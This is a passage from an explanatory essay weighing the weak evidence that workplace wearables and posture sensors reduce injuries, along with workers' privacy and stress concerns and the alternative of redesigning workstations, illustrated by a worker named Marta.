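An employer who calls this monitoring necessary should be able to show that it works, but the evidence is weak. In a review of 60 studies, Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, found strong potential for detecting risks but little consistent evidence of a sustained reduction in accidents. Most of the studies were short or took place in controlled conditions, and their devices and methods varied too much for the researchers to combine the results statistically.

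The US Government Accountability Office's *Wearable Technologies* (2024) similarly found limited evidence that posture sensors and exoskeletons reduce injuries in factories and warehouses. The improvements that sensor manufacturers reported came from their own case studies. Neither review examined a robot that slows down for a worker with a heart condition, so a system that acts on its readings might still do better than one that only sends alerts.

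It is also uncertain whether workers would accept a band like Marta's. Mendes and colleagues list privacy, usability and workers' acceptance among the main barriers to adoption. GAO mentions employees' concerns about the weight of the devices, as well as weak encryption that could expose their data. These findings don't show how many workers would accept the band, or whether protecting their pay would change their minds. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work, so the band could add to the strain it measures.

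Readings can be more useful for changing the workplace than for managing one person. If several workers bend awkwardly at the same station, Market Business News suggests, the cause may be a badly placed shelf, which repeated warnings to individuals would not fix. At the gearbox station, the employer could first move the housings within easier reach and try a slower pace for the whole team. If Marta's physician then found that she no longer needed the band, the employer would have little reason to collect her heart rate.
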